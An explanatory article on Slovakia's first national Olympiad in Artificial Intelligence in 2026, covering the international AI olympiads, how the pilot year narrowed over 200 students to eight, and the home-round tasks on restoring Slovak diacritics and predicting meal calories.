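# Slovakia's First Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

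## Science olympiads and the machine learning they now test

On 17 April 2026 the Slovak city of Košice hosted the final of the country's first national Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (Olympiáda v umelej inteligencii, or OAI), a contest in which secondary-school students write programs that learn from data. More than 200 students entered, and 37 solved the tasks in a remote home round. The best 24 earned a place in the five-and-a-half-hour final, according to *Stredoškoláci budú v Košiciach programovať umelú inteligenciu* (2026), a press release from Pavol Jozef Šafárik University (UPJŠ). The university's National Centre for the Digital Transformation of Education (NCDTV) and Faculty of Science ran this pilot year, and the national education project DiTEdu paid for it. Four students qualified for the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) in Astana, Kazakhstan, and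 four for a new Central European olympiad in Cluj-Napoca, Romania.

### How a science olympiad works

An international science olympiad is a yearly contest in one school subject, to which each country sends a few of its best secondary students. Slovakia takes part in many. Teraz.sk's *Žiaci získali na medzinárodných olympiádach 51 medailí* (2026) lists mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics, biology, geography and foreign languages among the subjects in which Slovak pupils did well, and describes artificial intelligence as a new field.

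The science olympiad most similar to the AI contests is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which tests programming. The Bulgarian professor Blagovest Sendov proposed it to UNESCO in 1987, and it was first held in Pravetz, Bulgaria, in May 1989. The *International Olympiad in Informatics Regulations* (2024) allow each country to send one to four contestants. Contestants may be no older than twenty on 1 July of the contest year and must have been at school, not university, the previous autumn. They travel as a national team but work alone at separate computers. Countries must choose them by ability, through a procedure open to all eligible students.

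The IOAI adopted most of this design. In its regulations, it describes national olympiads as "the base" of the international one (IOAI, 2025). Their early rounds should draw in as many students as possible, and their last rounds should be selective and prepare the winners to represent the country. Each country largely decides how to get from one to the other. The contest must be free, or nearly so, and open to everyone in the age range without discrimination. An organisation that wants to send a team also needs accreditation from the IOAI's board, which can withdraw it over serious irregularities in the selection. Countries usually choose their team through a national AI olympiad, but they may also use national competitions in informatics, mathematics or linguistics.

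About half of the contestants at a science olympiad win a medal. At the informatics olympiad, the gold boundary is the highest score that at least one twelfth of the contestants reach, the silver boundary is the highest that at least a quarter reach, and the bronze boundary is the highest that at least half reach. Gold therefore goes to roughly 1/12 of the contestants, silver to 1/6 and bronze to 1/4, a ratio of 1:2:3. With 120 contestants and no ties, that makes 10 gold medals, 20 silver and 30 bronze. Contestants who tie at a boundary all receive the better medal.

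The IOAI uses the same boundaries. AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026) reported that it awarded 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals in Astana. Under the rule, those 220 medals correspond to a field of 440, but the contest had about 470 entrants, so the organisers may have left some of them out of the calculation. The International Chemistry Olympiad keeps the 1:2:3 ratio but gives medals to more than half of the field. IChO (2026) recorded 227 medals among 363 contestants, or 62.5 per cent.

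Under such a rule, a medal shows a student's rank but not how many problems the student solved. A bronze means that the student finished in the upper half of a field of contestants, most of whom had already passed a selection at home. Bronze medalists from two different years may have solved quite different numbers of problems.

### From Burgas to Astana

The AI olympiad began in Bulgaria, as the informatics olympiad had before it. Its five initiators worked through the LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered there in December 2023. The first edition opened in Burgas in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. IOAI's *The World's Best Students in AI Honoured* (2024) put the number of students at nearly 200.

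The Burgas contest was for teams and had two rounds. In the scientific round, teams trained new models for three tasks, one in general machine learning, one in natural language processing (programs that handle text) and one in computer vision (programs that handle images). They had a month for a first set of tasks at home and eight hours for a second set on site. In the four-hour practical round, teams used existing AI tools, without training any models, to make an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star. According to IOAI's *2024 Bulgaria*, the jury gave medals in the scientific round to 21 of the 41 teams (4 gold, 7 silver and 10 bronze). The informatics olympiad applies the same rule to individual contestants.

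The August 2025 olympiad in Beijing introduced the format that Slovak students would face a year later. Medals now depended only on an individual contest, with six hours on each of two days, and the team event became a separate competition for trophies.

Accounts of the size of the Beijing edition differ, mostly because some predate it. In a press release before the opening, IOAI (2025) expected 310 students in 80 teams from 63 countries and territories. IOAI's *Mountains Crossed, Friendships Endure* (2025) recorded 77 teams from 61 countries and regions by the closing ceremony. NTU (2025), the Singapore university whose experts trained two of the top three contestants, put the number of contestants at 284. Part of the gap may come from GAITE, a simplified parallel contest for countries with little olympiad history, whose entrants compete for separate awards instead of medals. A year later,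 The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) still used the earlier figures of 310 students and 63 countries and territories.

The main contest in Astana had 471 students from 108 countries, including Slovakia for the first time, according to RKB's *Prebehla Medzinárodná olympiáda v umelej inteligencii (IOAI) 2026 v Astane (KZ)* (2026), a reader's report on the Czech technology site Root.cz. *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Turkish state research council TÜBİTAK, gives the number of students as 473. Either figure is about two thirds higher than the previous year's 284. RKB ranks the IOAI as already the second largest science olympiad, though it is the youngest.

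The IOAI's founders have kept more control than the founders of the IOI did. At the IOI, the assembly of delegation leaders owns the olympiad, and each country has one vote. The IOAI's highest body is also a General Assembly, but there each country has one vote, each board member has two and each member of the LERAI Foundation has three. The foundation owns the olympiad's name and logo, manages its money and holds three reserved seats on the board. It can also take over running the olympiad if the board stops functioning for three months.

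### A second olympiad with nearly the same name

The International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO) is separate from the IOAI. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana runs it, and organised the 2026 edition with ACM Slovenia, a computing society. The names are easy to confuse, and the IOAI's 2024 announcement from Burgas called its event the "First International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad". Both competitions also have links to UNESCO, as IRCAI works under UNESCO's auspices and the IOAI held its 2025 and 2026 editions under UNESCO patronage.

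The IAIO is much smaller. Its second edition, in Ljubljana in February 2026, had 98 students from 24 countries according to IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026), and 95 students according to UOI's *IAIO 2026* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian side. It also gives theory more weight than the IOAI, whose medal contest has no comparable theory paper and takes place at the computer on both days. In one IAIO round, students answer questions in mathematics, logic, physics and data science. In the other, they program solutions to sustainability problems on Zindi, an online platform for machine-learning competitions. The two scores are added together, and about half of the students again win medals, with 9 gold, 15 silver and 24 bronze awarded in Ljubljana.

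Slovakia's eight qualifiers went in both directions, since the Cluj-Napoca contest followed the standards of the IAIO, as UOI (2026) noted.

### What a contestant does

Suppose a task comes with 1,000 photographs of leaves, each labelled "oak" or "beech". The contestant also receives 500 unlabelled photographs, for which the organisers withhold the correct labels. The contestant must write a program that labels these 500 as well as possible.

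It is very hard to write rules that separate the two trees in every light and from every angle, so the contestant works from the examples. The contestant first chooses a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. At the start these numbers are arbitrary, and so are the model's guesses. To train the model, the computer runs it on some of the labelled photographs, measures how far the guesses are from the labels, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The skill lies in deciding which kind of model to use, whether to start from one already trained on other images, how to clean the data, and when to stop training.

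After training the model, the contestant submits its predictions for the 500 photographs. In other tasks, the contestant submits the trained model or the code, and the organisers run it on data the contestant has never seen.

A metric is the formula that turns predictions into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, but it can mislead when one answer is rare. Take 100 leaves of which only 10 are oak. A program that always answers "beech" has an accuracy of 90 per cent and never finds an oak. Now take a model that marks 8 leaves as oak and is right about 6 of them. Its accuracy is 94 per cent, which looks like a small gain. A metric called F1 brings out the difference. It combines the share of the marked leaves that really are oak (6 of 8, the precision) with the share of the oaks that the model found (6 of 10, the recall):

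F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The program that always answers "beech" gets an F1 of zero. Each task statement names its metric, and a contestant who trains for accuracy when the organisers measure F1 can lose many points.

The raw number still needs a scale, and this is the use of a baseline, a simple solution against which the organisers measure better ones. In its contest rules for Beijing, IOAI (2025) set the baseline at zero points and the best achievable result at 100:

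points = 100 × (submission − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The maximum is the higher of the best contestant's result and nine tenths of the result of the scientific committee's own solution. In the formula's worked example, the baseline has an accuracy of 60 per cent, the committee's solution 95 per cent and the best contestant 90 per cent. Nine tenths of 95 is 85.5, so the maximum is 90. A student with an accuracy of 85 per cent receives 100 × 25/30, or 83.33 points. Because the score depends partly on other contestants, the same program would have earned 73.53 points if the best contestant had reached 94 per cent.

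The test answers are hidden because models can overfit. A model with enough adjustable numbers can in effect memorise its 1,000 training photographs, so that it classifies all of them correctly but does little better than the baseline on new leaves. Its performance on the training data doesn't reveal this. To guard against it, contestants train the model on only some of the labelled photographs, perhaps 800, and check it on the other 200.

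In Beijing the organisers used two hidden sets of examples. During the contest, students saw their scores on the validation data, along with the baseline and the best score so far. Their final results came from the test data, on which they got no feedback until the contest was over. The separation matters because a student who submits repeatedly, keeping whatever change raises the live score, can overfit to the validation data too.

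IOAI contestants have six hours a day for about three tasks, far less time than entrants have to refine their models on Kaggle, the best-known platform for machine-learning competitions. An approach that needs five hours of training is therefore of little use, even if it would produce a good model.

### How this differs from an informatics olympiad

A typical informatics problem might be to find the shortest route between two towns, given a map of roads and their lengths. Every map has a correct answer, and a student can prove that a given algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, will always find it. The difficulty is inventing an algorithm that is both correct and fast enough.

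Under the 2025 contest rules of the IOI, students write their programs in C++, and the grading system runs each program on a series of test cases with time and memory limits. A program that exceeds a limit gets zero for that case. The score for each part of a task is normally the lowest score on any of its cases, so a program that answers 49 cases correctly and fails the fiftieth can get zero for that part. In the leaf task, 49 right answers out of 50 would be 98 per cent accuracy and very possibly the best result in the contest. The two kinds of contest overlap somewhat, because some informatics tasks give partial credit for an answer that is good but not the best possible.

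Test data also play a different role in machine learning than in informatics. The informatics olympiad forbids contestants to work out the test cases from the grader's feedback and tailor a program to them. The organisers treat this as cheating if the program would solve significantly fewer cases on an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed. Honest informatics contestants can largely ignore this problem because a correct algorithm works on any valid input, but in machine learning they can accidentally build a model with much the same flaw by training it for too long on too few examples.

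## How more than 200 students were narrowed to eight

A year before the Košice final, Slovakia had no AI olympiad and no team for the international one. Two computer scientists at UPJŠ, Andrejková and Krivoš-Belluš (2025), asked whether the country wanted to take part and, if so, how to begin. They raised these questions in *Medzinárodná olympiáda v umelej inteligencii*, slides for DidInfo, a conference on the teaching of informatics. One option they suggested was to start within the existing informatics olympiad. They also asked how to prepare students across the whole country, since secondary-school curricula cover only some of the IOAI's topics.

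A home task from the 2024 olympiad in Burgas was presented to show the level of difficulty. A fictional company, BOBAI, builds all its text products on mBERT, a language model trained on text in about a hundred languages, and a large client wants support for a language not among them. Contestants had to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, for the new language without using any other pretrained language model. Training could take at most eight hours on one specified type of graphics processor, and the classifier had to label 500 samples in under five minutes. The organisers released the test texts only 48 hours before the deadline. Contestants submitted their predictions, the trained model and working code to reproduce it.

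A student who was good at school informatics could probably write the code for such a task but would have learned little of the machine learning behind it. Without a course, the contestants in a Slovak contest would have been mostly self-taught.

### The project that paid

The course and the contest both came out of DiTEdu, an existing national project for the digital transformation of schools. According to UPJŠ's *Národný projekt „Digitálna transformácia vzdelávania a školy“ sa naplno rozbieha* (2024), the project is funded through Program Slovensko, Slovakia's programme for spending EU structural funds. The National Institute of Education and Youth (NIVAM) receives the grant, and its partners are UPJŠ, Comenius University in Bratislava and the education ministry. The first activities began in September 2023, and the project runs until 31 August 2028.

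Most of DiTEdu's nine strands of work concern teachers and schools, and none is an olympiad. One trains "digital coordinators", who support the use of technology in their schools, and another tests a new informatics-focused programme at ten gymnáziá (academic secondary schools). The contest fits most easily under the ninth strand, which covers popularisation, though UPJŠ did not say which part of the project paid for it. The older strands gave the olympiad a way to reach schools. By February 2024, the coordinators' training had 385 participants and their club had 590.

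NCDTV, the centre that ran the pilot year, is a product of DiTEdu. *Memorandum o porozumení a spolupráci*, a cooperation agreement between UPJŠ and the national digital skills coalition Digitálna koalícia, describes NCDTV as an association of workplaces at Comenius University and UPJŠ, administered from UPJŠ. The staff who organised the olympiad therefore worked at universities, although the grant went to NIVAM, which took over as organiser after the pilot year. The ministry's visible role was smaller. The education minister, Tomáš Drucker, was patron of the final, and his state secretary, Róbert Zsembera, called AI one of the ministry's priorities.

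The project also had some AI teaching material to build on. OECD's *DiTEdu* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, links the project to the earlier National IT Academy and to study materials for new school subjects such as neural networks and programming languages for AI. The entry lists the academy as the responsible organisation and 2022 as the starting year. Neither matches UPJŠ's account, and the entry seems to treat the two projects as one.

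Neither account gives DiTEdu's budget, and UPJŠ did not state the cost of the olympiad in its press releases on the pilot year. Unless someone extends the project, its funding will last only two school years after the pilot.

### A week to sign up

Registration opened at 8 a.m. on 16 September 2025 and closed on 22 September. UPJŠ announced it on the second day in the press release *Slovenská republika sa po prvýkrát zapája do Medzinárodnej olympiády v umelej inteligencii* (2025). A school that learned of the olympiad from it had four working days to act, counting the day of the announcement. Schools with a digital coordinator may have heard earlier.

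Any gymnázium or vocational secondary school could join if at least one of its informatics teachers registered through a new teachers' club for the olympiad and at least one student registered through the NCDTV website. UPJŠ described this as simple and accessible, which it was for schools with a willing teacher. But under the published conditions, a student could not enter if their teacher was not interested or missed the registration week. That is hard to reconcile with the IOAI's wish for national contests open to everyone in the age range, although UPJŠ did not say how strictly it applied the teacher requirement or whether it turned anyone away.

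It made sense to insist that teachers take the course, since students leave school within a few years and a trained teacher can prepare the next group. UPJŠ had trained informatics teachers under DiTEdu before. UPJŠ's *The innovation training of secondary and primary school informatics teachers is completed* (2024) describes a 50-lesson programme in which fifteen teachers from eastern Slovakia studied AI alongside cybersecurity, problem solving and programming. The olympiad course was about twice as long, covered only AI, and put students in the same online lessons as their teachers.

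### Ninety-six hours of lessons

Teaching began online on 28 September, six days after registration closed. The programme ran to 96 hours in four blocks:

- basic skills and classical machine learning, meaning methods older and simpler than today's large neural networks
- neural networks and deep learning, where a model passes data through many layers of adjustable numbers
- computer vision
- natural language processing

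These are the four headings of the IOAI's 2025 syllabus, in the same wording and order in which Andrejková and Krivoš-Belluš had listed them in April. The organisers had evidently decided to teach towards the international contest rather than build a gentler Slovak programme first. The syllabus separates theory (how a method works and why) from practice (what it does, when to use it and how to code it), and expects both for some topics. UPJŠ did not state how it divided the 96 hours among the blocks.

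The four blocks followed the 2025 headings, and their titles left out at least one field that came up in Astana. UPJŠ later listed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, among the fields that the tasks there came from. The lessons may still have touched on it.

This was a heavy commitment for a student with a full school timetable. The first lesson and the final were just under 29 weeks apart. Lessons spread over all of those weeks, including holidays, would have averaged 3.3 hours a week. The weekly load was probably higher, because the students also had to solve the home round before April.

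UPJŠ planned to set home assignments after the lessons and said it would choose the best students for two training camps. It did not say whether these assignments were the home round. If they were, the camps would have come after the home round, either before or after the final. It is unclear whether either camp took place. In April 2026 UPJŠ mentioned only several months of preparation, and in August it credited NCDTV with preparing the Slovak delegation for Astana but did not describe how.

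### Where most of the students left

All the figures for the pilot year come from the organiser, UPJŠ. It published most of them on 15 April 2026, two days before the contest, and added the number of qualifiers in August.

| Stage | Students | Share of previous stage | Share of all entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the olympiad | more than 200 | – | 100% |
| Solved the home round | 37 | under 18.5% | under 18.5% |
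| Reached the final | 24 | 65% | under 12% |
| Qualified for an international contest | 8 | 33% | under 4% |

More than 200 students entered, and 37 solved the home-round tasks. The other 163 or more, about 85 per cent of all those who did not qualify, were out before the organisers ranked any work. The home round then eliminated 13 students and the final another 16, leaving eight.

In April, UPJŠ said that more than 200 students from all types of secondary school had "joined" (*zapojili sa do*) the olympiad. In September it had used the same expression for a school's registration, so the figure most likely counts students who signed up during the one-week registration period or soon after. It would then include students who came only for the lessons, and some who tried a few sessions and stopped. It may also include students who signed up because their teacher could not take the course without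 bringing at least one student. The figure does not include teachers, and UPJŠ did not say how many teachers or schools took part.

UPJŠ described no cut between registration and the home round. The only earlier selection it had announced was for the camps, and the announcement did not bar students who weren't selected from continuing. Most of the missing students therefore probably dropped out or never intended to compete. Some may have tried the tasks, which included planning healthy menus and restoring missing accents in Slovak text, but submitted nothing. UPJŠ did not define a "solver", so a few may have submitted work that didn't count.

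Of the 37 students who finished the home round, nearly two in three reached Košice and eight went on to an international contest. In the pilot year, far more students dropped out by not finishing the home round than by being ranked too low. The eight qualifiers were therefore the best of those 37 by the organisers' measure, but not necessarily the best of the original group of more than 200. Some of the students who didn't finish may have had as much ability but less time, or less help at school.

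The figures also don't show whether the lessons worked. The course might deserve much of the credit for the 37 students who reached the end if most of them had followed all 96 hours, but if most could already train models in September, it had mainly found students who were ready. Attendance records and a short test at the start would distinguish these cases. UPJŠ released no such data with its totals.

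The competition's structure probably contributed to the drop. There was no easier round between the one-week registration and the demanding tasks in which a beginner could get a modest result and a reason to continue. The next year's competition has one more step. The Slovak education ministry's rules for the olympiad, *Organizačný poriadok súťaže Olympiáda v umelej inteligencii*, provide for home preparation, a regional round and a national round.

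### Three days in Košice

The 24 finalists met at UPJŠ from 16 to 18 April 2026. The programme opened on Thursday afternoon at the Faculty of Science, and the contest ran on Friday from 8:30 to 14:00. The organisers were to announce the results at 17:00 that day in the university's historic hall, between talks by AI experts.

This timetable left three hours to score 24 students' work. A jury would have little time to read the code and explanations by hand, but a program could easily compare predictions with hidden answers, as at the IOAI. Automatic marking therefore seems more likely, although UPJŠ did not describe its scoring.

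Even less information is available about the tasks. Before the contest, Andrejková, the olympiad's academic guarantor, promised "even more demanding challenges" than those of the home round. UPJŠ's April release predates the final, and its later one, *Bronz z Astany aj z Cluj-Napoca* (2026), contains no tasks, scores or ranking. No results list from Košice has been found elsewhere, nor has the name of the first national champion.

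Without the scores, nobody outside the organising team can judge how clear-cut the selection was. The eighth student may have beaten the ninth by a wide margin or by a fraction of a point on one task. With only one contest day, luck is more likely to decide a close result, because a student who chooses the wrong model early in the morning can lose much of the score and has no second day to recover. The finalists also had less than half the time the IOAI allows. RKB's *Prvý ročník Európskej olympiády v AI (EUROAI)* reports that contestants in Cluj-Napoca had ten hours over two days. Carrying over points from the home round would have made the ranking steadier, but whether the organisers did this is also unknown.

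A one-day final had advantages for a pilot. Students missed only two days of school, Thursday and Friday, and NCDTV had to prepare only one set of tasks.

UPJŠ said the olympiad aimed to develop talent and encourage young people to study informatics and take up research, and it included lectures and discussions with university teachers in the programme. The dean of the Faculty of Science, Roman Soták, pointed out that the faculty had offered a degree in data analysis and AI for six years. The final in Košice was also a chance for the faculty to meet 24 likely applicants who had already shown they could finish a difficult piece of work in its field.

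### Four places in Astana and four in Cluj-Napoca

Sending four students to each event suited both contests. According to RKB, a delegation to the Cluj-Napoca contest, by then called EUROAI, consisted of four contestants and two leaders. Teams at the previous year's IOAI in Beijing had averaged just under four students.

There is no record of how the organisers divided the students between the two contests, as UPJŠ gave only the total for each. They may have sent the top four to Astana, the larger and older contest, and the next four to Cluj-Napoca, though age limits, exam dates or the students' own wishes could have changed that order. The contests did not overlap, so the same four students could in principle have entered both. Choosing eight different students doubled the number who gained international experience, but may have weakened the team at one of the events.

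The places in Cluj-Napoca may also have been a late addition. UPJŠ mentioned only the international olympiad as the prize when it opened registration in September and again two days before the final. It included the Cluj-Napoca contest in its August account, after both events were over.

That account names one of the eight qualifiers, Jozef Steinhübl of the Gymnázium Karola Štúra in Modra, who won a bronze medal in Astana. Modra is near Bratislava, at the other end of the country from Košice, so the online course and home round reached at least one strong student far from Košice. UPJŠ did not give his place in the national final, or the names and schools of the other seven.

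## What the qualifying tasks asked students to build

UPJŠ named only two of the home-round tasks, one about healthy menus and one about missing accents. Andrejková said that until recently such problems had challenged professionals too.

Two of the full assignments are on NIVAM's website. In NIVAM's *Predikcia energetickej hodnoty jedál a tvorba zdravšej alternatívy pomocou AI* (2025), students predict how many calories a meal contains and then program a healthier version of it. In NIVAM's *Diakritika* (2025), they build a system that restores missing accents in Slovak sentences. These are Tasks 1 and 3, so there was probably a Task 2, but no description of it seems to be public.

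### Why a dictionary is not enough

Many Slovaks leave out diacritics when they type on a phone, and their friends understand them anyway. This is harder for a program because some different words look the same without the marks. "Sud" may stand for *sud* (barrel) or *súd* (court). "Sud rozhodol" should become "Súd rozhodol" (the court decided), while "Sud piva" (a barrel of beer) is already correct. The Slovak research institute KInIT gives another example in its *Diacritics Restorer*, where "zastavka" may be *zástavka* (a small flag) or *zastávka* (a bus stop).

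The Slovak letter *a* can also be *á* or *ä*, and *z*, *s* and *t* each have one accented form, so "zastavka" has 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 possible spellings. A dictionary rules out nearly all of them, but it contains the words for both the flag and the bus stop, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Choosing the most frequent form

The simplest remedy is to count. Let V(x) be the set of valid words that look like x without their diacritics, and C(v) the number of times the word v occurs in a large collection of correctly written text. The program chooses

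ŷ = the v in V(x) with the largest C(v)

Suppose that *súd* (court) occurs 900 times in the collection and *sud* (barrel) 100 times. These counts, like those in the worked examples below, are invented. The program then writes *súd* every time, which is right in 90 per cent of cases but wrong when the text means a barrel of beer.

This crude method works well over a whole text. Náplava, Straka and colleagues tested it on many languages in *Diacritics Restoration Using Neural Networks* (2018), with dictionaries built from roughly a billion words each. In their Slovak sample, 41.4 per cent of words had at least one diacritic, so a program that changed nothing would have got 58.6 per cent right. Choosing each word's most frequent form from the dictionary got 96.65 per cent right. Evidently, most words have only one common form, and the difficulty lies mostly in the few that have more.

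### Scoring whole sentences

To separate the court from the barrel, a program has to take the neighbouring words into account. One way is to estimate how probable each candidate sentence is and choose the most probable. The simplest version considers words in pairs:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that w₂ comes next after w₁. The obvious estimate is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first word occurs. A pair that is missing from the collection would then have a probability of zero, and so would every sentence containing it, however sensible. A common correction adds one to each pair count and adds the size of the vocabulary, V, to the denominator:

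P(w₂ | w₁) = (C(w₁ w₂) + 1) / (C(w₁) + V)

This example uses the same counts of 900 and 100, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Only the ratio between the candidates matters, so the first word can have a probability of 0.9 for *súd* and 0.1 for *sud*.

| Candidate | Pair count (invented) | P(second word \| first word) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| súd rozhodol | 45 | 46/1,900 = 0.0242 | 0.0218 |
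| sud rozhodol | 0 | 1/1,100 = 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| súd piva | 0 | 1/1,900 = 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| sud piva | 20 | 21/1,100 = 0.0191 | 0.0019 |

The program now gets both phrases right. *Súd* starts with a ninefold advantage, but "sud piva" still scores about four times as high as "súd piva".

The number of candidates grows quickly with sentence length. Ten words with two possible forms each make 1,024 sentences. Because the formula links each word only to the one before it, the program can keep the best sequence leading to each form of the current word and discard the rest. That takes four comparisons per step, or 36 for the whole sentence.

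The same property is the method's main weakness. In "Súd v Košiciach rozhodol" (the court in Košice decided), the word after *súd* is only a preposition, which could just as easily follow the word for barrel. Longer sequences of three, four or five words help, but each one is rarer, so the counts need much more text. DIAKRITIK, a tool the Slovak National Corpus (SNC) released in 2014, lets users choose the sequence length. Its "naïve" mode picks the most common form, and another mode uses sequences of n words, where a higher n improves accuracy but takes more computation.

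### Labelling each character

A neural network can handle the task as a series of small classification problems. For each character in the sentence, it outputs either the same character or an accented variant.

The network of Náplava and colleagues first replaces each character with a list of adjustable numbers. Two chains of calculations then run through the sentence, one from left to right and the other from right to left, and each carries information from the characters it has passed. At every position the network adds the two results together. The output for the *u* in "sud" can therefore depend on a verb several words later. Finally, the network computes a score z for each possible letter and converts the scores into probabilities:

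P(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), summed over all letters k

Suppose the network gives plain *u* a score of 2.0 and *ú* a score of 0.5 in "sud piva", and all other letters have scores low enough to ignore. Then P(u) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82, and the program leaves the letter unchanged. In "sud rozhodol", the scores might be 0.2 and 2.6, which gives *ú* a probability of about 0.92.

Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P(correct letter), summed over all characters. A correct letter given a probability of 0.82 adds 0.20 to this sum, while one given only 0.18 adds 1.71, so confident mistakes add the most. Training examples are easy to produce because a script can strip the diacritics from any correctly written text.

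Náplava and colleagues also combined the network with a language model that scores sequences of up to five words:

score = (1 − α) × log P(network) + α × log P(language model)

The weight α sets how much each part counts. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that worked best on sentences they had set aside. As the program moved through a sentence, it kept only the eight best partial versions.

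### The task in three parts

NIVAM gave contestants less freedom than this range of methods suggests, because they had to use SlovakBERT. *SlovakBERT* (Pikuliak, Grivalský and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a masked language model for Slovak, trained to fill in hidden parts of a text. NIVAM divided the task into three parts worth 30, 20 and 50 points.

For the first 30 points, students turned Slovak Wikipedia into training data. They removed tables, templates and other markup, split the articles into sentences, and stripped the diacritics to make at least 10,000 pairs of sentences with and without them. A working program earned up to 10 points and enough pairs another 10. Data quality and documentation were together worth five points, and code that others could rerun to get the same data was worth another five. NIVAM recommended keeping a tenth of the pairs for checking the model, but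 didn't mention that neighbouring sentences from one article should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the check is less reliable, because the test sentences can include names and phrases from the training data. Náplava and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by whole articles.

The 20-point part allowed no further training. A student could hide "sud", have SlovakBERT estimate the probability of each candidate in the gap, and choose the more probable one. But the probabilities are not always directly comparable, because SlovakBERT works with pieces of words (it may split *krásny*, "beautiful", into *krá* and *sny*) and two spellings of the same word can have different numbers of pieces. The surrounding words have also lost their diacritics, so they do not resemble normal Slovak. One of NIVAM's suggestions was to restore the text in rounds, a little at a time, so that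 each round starts from a better sentence.

For the last 50 points, students fine-tuned SlovakBERT, continuing its training on this one task. They could use only the Wikipedia data from the first part, and their solution had to run on the free version of Google Colab, which provides graphics processors for sessions of about 12 hours. The Colab rule was sensible for a national contest because it meant that an expensive computer at home gave a student little advantage.

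Náplava, Straka and Straková had already shown in *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language* (2021) that this kind of approach works. They fine-tuned a multilingual relative of SlovakBERT to output an instruction for each piece of a word, such as "add an acute accent to the second letter" or "keep". Slovak needed 785 different instructions. Training took about 14 days per language, far longer than a Colab session lasts, so the students could not repeat the experiment.

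It is harder to say how much data the students needed. When Náplava and colleagues trained their 2018 network on Czech, 50,000 sentences were enough to beat a dictionary that picked each word's most frequent form, based on all 8.2 million sentences. The network's accuracy kept rising up to about five million sentences. NIVAM's minimum of 10,000 pairs is much lower, but the students started with a model already trained on Slovak.

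### Accuracy in words and in letters

NIVAM scored the two restoration parts by letters. Its metric counts only the 14 letters that can carry a diacritic in Slovak, such as *a*, *c* and *z*:

accuracy = correct letters among those that can carry a diacritic / all such letters

If a program's only error in the sentence "Môj pes má rád kosti" (my dog likes bones) is writing *ma* instead of *má*, it gets 10 of the 11 letters that can carry a diacritic right, an accuracy of 90.9 per cent. NIVAM's worked example gives 83.3 per cent for the same error. It lists only six letters, one of which is not in the sentence, and leaves out others that are in NIVAM's table of letters. A student who programmed the metric from the example would have got different scores from one who followed the table.

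Researchers usually report word accuracy, where one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Four of the five words about the dog are right, so the word accuracy is 80 per cent. If the program had changed nothing, it would have scored 72.7 per cent by letters and 40 per cent by words.

The published results for Slovak are all word accuracies, measured on the same test collection of Wikipedia sentences. The first four in the table below come from the 2018 paper and the last from the 2021 paper.

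| Method | Slovak words restored correctly | Wrong words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent form | 97.34% | 26.6 |
| Frequency combined with context | 98.37% | 16.3 |
| Character network | 98.84% | 11.6 |
| Character network with language model | 99.09% | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT | 99.32% | 6.8 |

Using context removes nearly 40% of the errors that remain after counting, and the best neural model removes about 75% of them. KInIT's free tool, a character network trained on the 2018 data, got two words wrong in a 437-word article about the tool. The best model in the table would be expected to make about three errors in a text of that length, so the result is good, but it is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy.

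On NIVAM's leaderboard these differences would have looked much smaller. If an average word has three letters that can carry a diacritic, and a wrong word normally contains one wrong letter, a program that always chose the most frequent form would score about 99.1 per cent by letters and the fine-tuned model about 99.8. A contestant might have thought a score of 99 per cent was nearly perfect, although the simpler program would have done as well. NIVAM did not explain how it converted accuracy into points, and neither the test sentences nor the students' scores appear to be public. Ties went to the student who had submitted earlier.

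Some of the words still counted as errors are actually correct. Náplava and colleagues had annotators examine 3,742 words that their 2021 model had apparently got wrong in Czech, a close relative of Slovak. In 19 per cent of cases both the model's word and the original were acceptable, and in 25 per cent the model was right and the original was wrong. Only 50 of the 2,084 genuine errors required context from outside the sentence to correct, so NIVAM lost little by having students work sentence by sentence. The Czech model also did about as well on school essays and web discussions as on Wikipedia, which is encouraging for using such a program on phone messages.

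The 2021 result appears to be the best published for Slovak. More recent studies have tested large language models on other languages, with mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) found GPT-4 very effective, especially when the prompt included several examples. *Yo-ByT5* (2026), a study of the West African language Yorùbá, found that the open model gpt-oss:120b often changed more than the diacritics. It preserved the underlying text in 53.4 per cent of the shortest sentences and in just 3.0 per cent of the longest. Slovak may well be easier for such models, but any model that writes out a new sentence can replace or drop a word. A simple program can detect this by stripping the diacritics from the output and comparing the result with the input. Any difference means that the model has altered the text.

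### Predicting the calories in a meal

The food task is much less like a research problem. Students downloaded FoodData Central, the US Department of Agriculture's database of foods and their nutrients, and made up at least 50 meals of three to ten ingredients each. A meal might be 150 g of apples, 30 g of lettuce and 50 g of bananas. If gᵢ is the weight of an ingredient in grams and eᵢ its energy in kilocalories per 100 g, the meal's energy is

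E = Σ gᵢ × eᵢ / 100

With rounded values of 50, 15 and 90 kcal per 100 g, this example totals 75 + 4.5 + 45 = 124.5 kcal. Students then built at least two machine-learning models to predict a meal's calorie total, training them on about 80 per cent of their meals and testing them on the rest.

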